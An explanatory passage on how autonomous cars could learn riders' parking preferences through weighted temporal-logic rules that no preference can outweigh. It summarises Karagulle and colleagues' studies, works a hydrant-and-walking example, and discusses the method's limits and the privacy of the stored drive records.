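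Adding different quantities into one score is reasonable when people should trade them off, as with shade and walking. It is riskier when one of them is safety. Wang and colleagues' personalised car used weights for safety, speed and comfort, and with one driver's profile, an aggressive instruction lowered its driving score. A parking fine also adds one more quantity to the total. Waymo's fines came to about $115 a ticket, and a company could decide that a convenient stop was worth that much.

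Ranking the criteria also creates problems. If every free place breaks a rule, the car needs a fallback, such as circling the block or asking the passenger to accept a longer walk. And if the first criterion is to be as safe as possible, the car will always take the place a few centimetres further from traffic, and Sam's wish for shade will never count. The first criterion therefore has to be a minimum level of safety. Somebody has to set that level, because measurements alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

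### Learning that can't outweigh a rule

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) build the ranking into the learning method. They write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as speed and position change over time. One rule is that the car must eventually stop before the stop sign.

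Each rule gives a drive a margin, which is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. When a drive has to obey two rules, its score is

score = min(w₁ × margin on rule 1, w₂ × margin on rule 2)

where the system learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from the person's choices between pairs of drives. The weights are always positive, so they can't turn a negative margin into a positive one. One broken rule makes the whole score negative, whatever the person prefers.

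For example, suppose a stop has to be at least 5 metres from a hydrant and within 30 metres' walk of the door.

| Place | Hydrant margin | Walking margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 m from the hydrant, 5 m walk | −3 | 25 | −3 | −15 |
| B: 15 m from the hydrant, 25 m walk | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: 7 m from the hydrant, 15 m walk | 2 | 15 | 2 | 10 |

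The first pair of weights selects B and the second selects C, which has the shorter walk. No positive weights select A. The rider who gets the shorter walk has the higher weight on the hydrant. An engineer could easily misread these weights, because the score depends on the smallest term, so raising the hydrant weight makes the hydrant less likely to decide the result.

Some rules can't be obeyed by a margin, since a car has either stopped completely or not. Karagulle and colleagues give such a rule a value of plus infinity when the car obeys it and minus infinity when it doesn't. An obeyed rule therefore doesn't affect the minimum, and the other rules determine the score. A ban on stopping in bicycle lanes would work the same way.

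The test of the method used two simulated situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, with eight people in each. Each person compared 50 pairs of lawful drives. The system learned from 35 of the pairs and predicted the person's choices in the other 15. It was right 77 per cent of the time for the stop sign, where two standard methods scored 76 and 77 per cent, and 91 per cent of the time for the crossing, where they scored 88 and 89 per cent. So the guarantee didn't reduce accuracy, at least in these situations.

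The methods differed much more when one drive in each pair broke the law. Using one participant's stop-sign data, Karagulle and colleagues' method favoured the lawful drive in all 100 pairs, as its mathematics guarantees. The standard methods did so in only 40 and 31 per cent. Their inputs included the information they needed, the unweighted rule score, but their training data contained no unlawful drives. After training on 50 mixed pairs as well, they favoured the lawful drive in 87 and 100 per cent of new pairs. A method can therefore learn a rule from examples, but that doesn't guarantee that the car will always follow it.

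Fifty comparisons were a lot to ask of people. In a later study, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues asked for at most 12, choosing each for how informative it was likely to be. Eleven people sat in a driving simulator and compared recorded drives past a pedestrian crossing and around a slower car. The learned weights matched 94 per cent of the answers used for training and 79 per cent of new ones. Guessing would match 50 per cent.

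Each person got only three new questions in each situation, and one of them should have been easy because it compared the drives that the system ranked highest and lowest. The participants also judged drives that professional racing drivers had recorded, and never rode in a car that used their own weights.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on the rules and the sensors. If the camera misses the hydrant, A gets a positive score. If every free place breaks a rule, all the scores are negative, and the learned weights determine which violation counts as least bad.

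The method can also express tastes only through conditions that an engineer has written. For the crossing, Karagulle and colleagues added limits on acceleration and jerk that any reasonable drive would meet, only to provide more conditions for expressing people's preferences. Sam would need a condition about shade. The 30-metre limit on walking in the example is also a condition of this kind, and it has to be generous because a 35-metre walk counts as a violation in the score, just as blocking a hydrant does.

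Even with the right conditions, a formula can't represent some preferences. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two conditions joined by "and", and four options that range from very good on the first condition to very good on the second. The paper lists 7 of the 24 possible orders as achievable, but working through the weights gives only 6. None of those 6 suits a person who prefers both extremes to the compromises. Adding a second copy of the conditions, joined by "or" and with its own weights, makes all 24 orders possible without changing which options are lawful.

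The most relevant extension for a car that learns from Sam's drives is *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025). It learns from demonstrations by choosing the weights that give the demonstrated drives the highest total score. But raising a weight never lowers the score of a lawful drive, so setting every weight to its maximum gives the highest total, whoever was driving. The method allows a penalty on large weights, which could prevent this. The experiments used comparisons and Formula 1 race results, so they don't show whether the method can learn one person's taste from demonstrations.

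### What riders can choose now, and what a car would have to remember

Commercial services offer something much simpler. Waymo describes its cars moving down the street or circling the block to find a suitable place, but doesn't mention learning where a particular rider likes to get out. Tesla's October 2025 release notes for version 14 of its Full Self-Driving software describe a menu for choosing where the car should park on arrival: in a car park, on the street, in a driveway, in a garage or at the kerb. The menu is easy to understand and to correct, but it can't capture the difference between Dora's preference and Sam's, because A, B and C are all on the same street.

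To learn the difference, a car would need records that a menu doesn't require. A list of someone's stops can reveal where they live and which clinic they visit. Their reasons for choosing those stops may be even more private, as with the rider who doesn't want the neighbours to see the taxi. The camera images also show passers-by who never agreed to take part.

The finished program usually reveals less than the drives. "Distance to door ≤ 10" reveals little about Dora, although a condition about kerb ramps would probably disclose a disability. A company could therefore keep the program and delete the drives, but SYNAPSE checks every revised program against the earlier drives and could no longer do so. For conditions about distance, the company could delete the images and addresses and keep only the measured distances and the rider's verdicts, since the solver uses nothing else. But if the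 rider later mentioned something new, such as bins, the car could not look for them in the old images.
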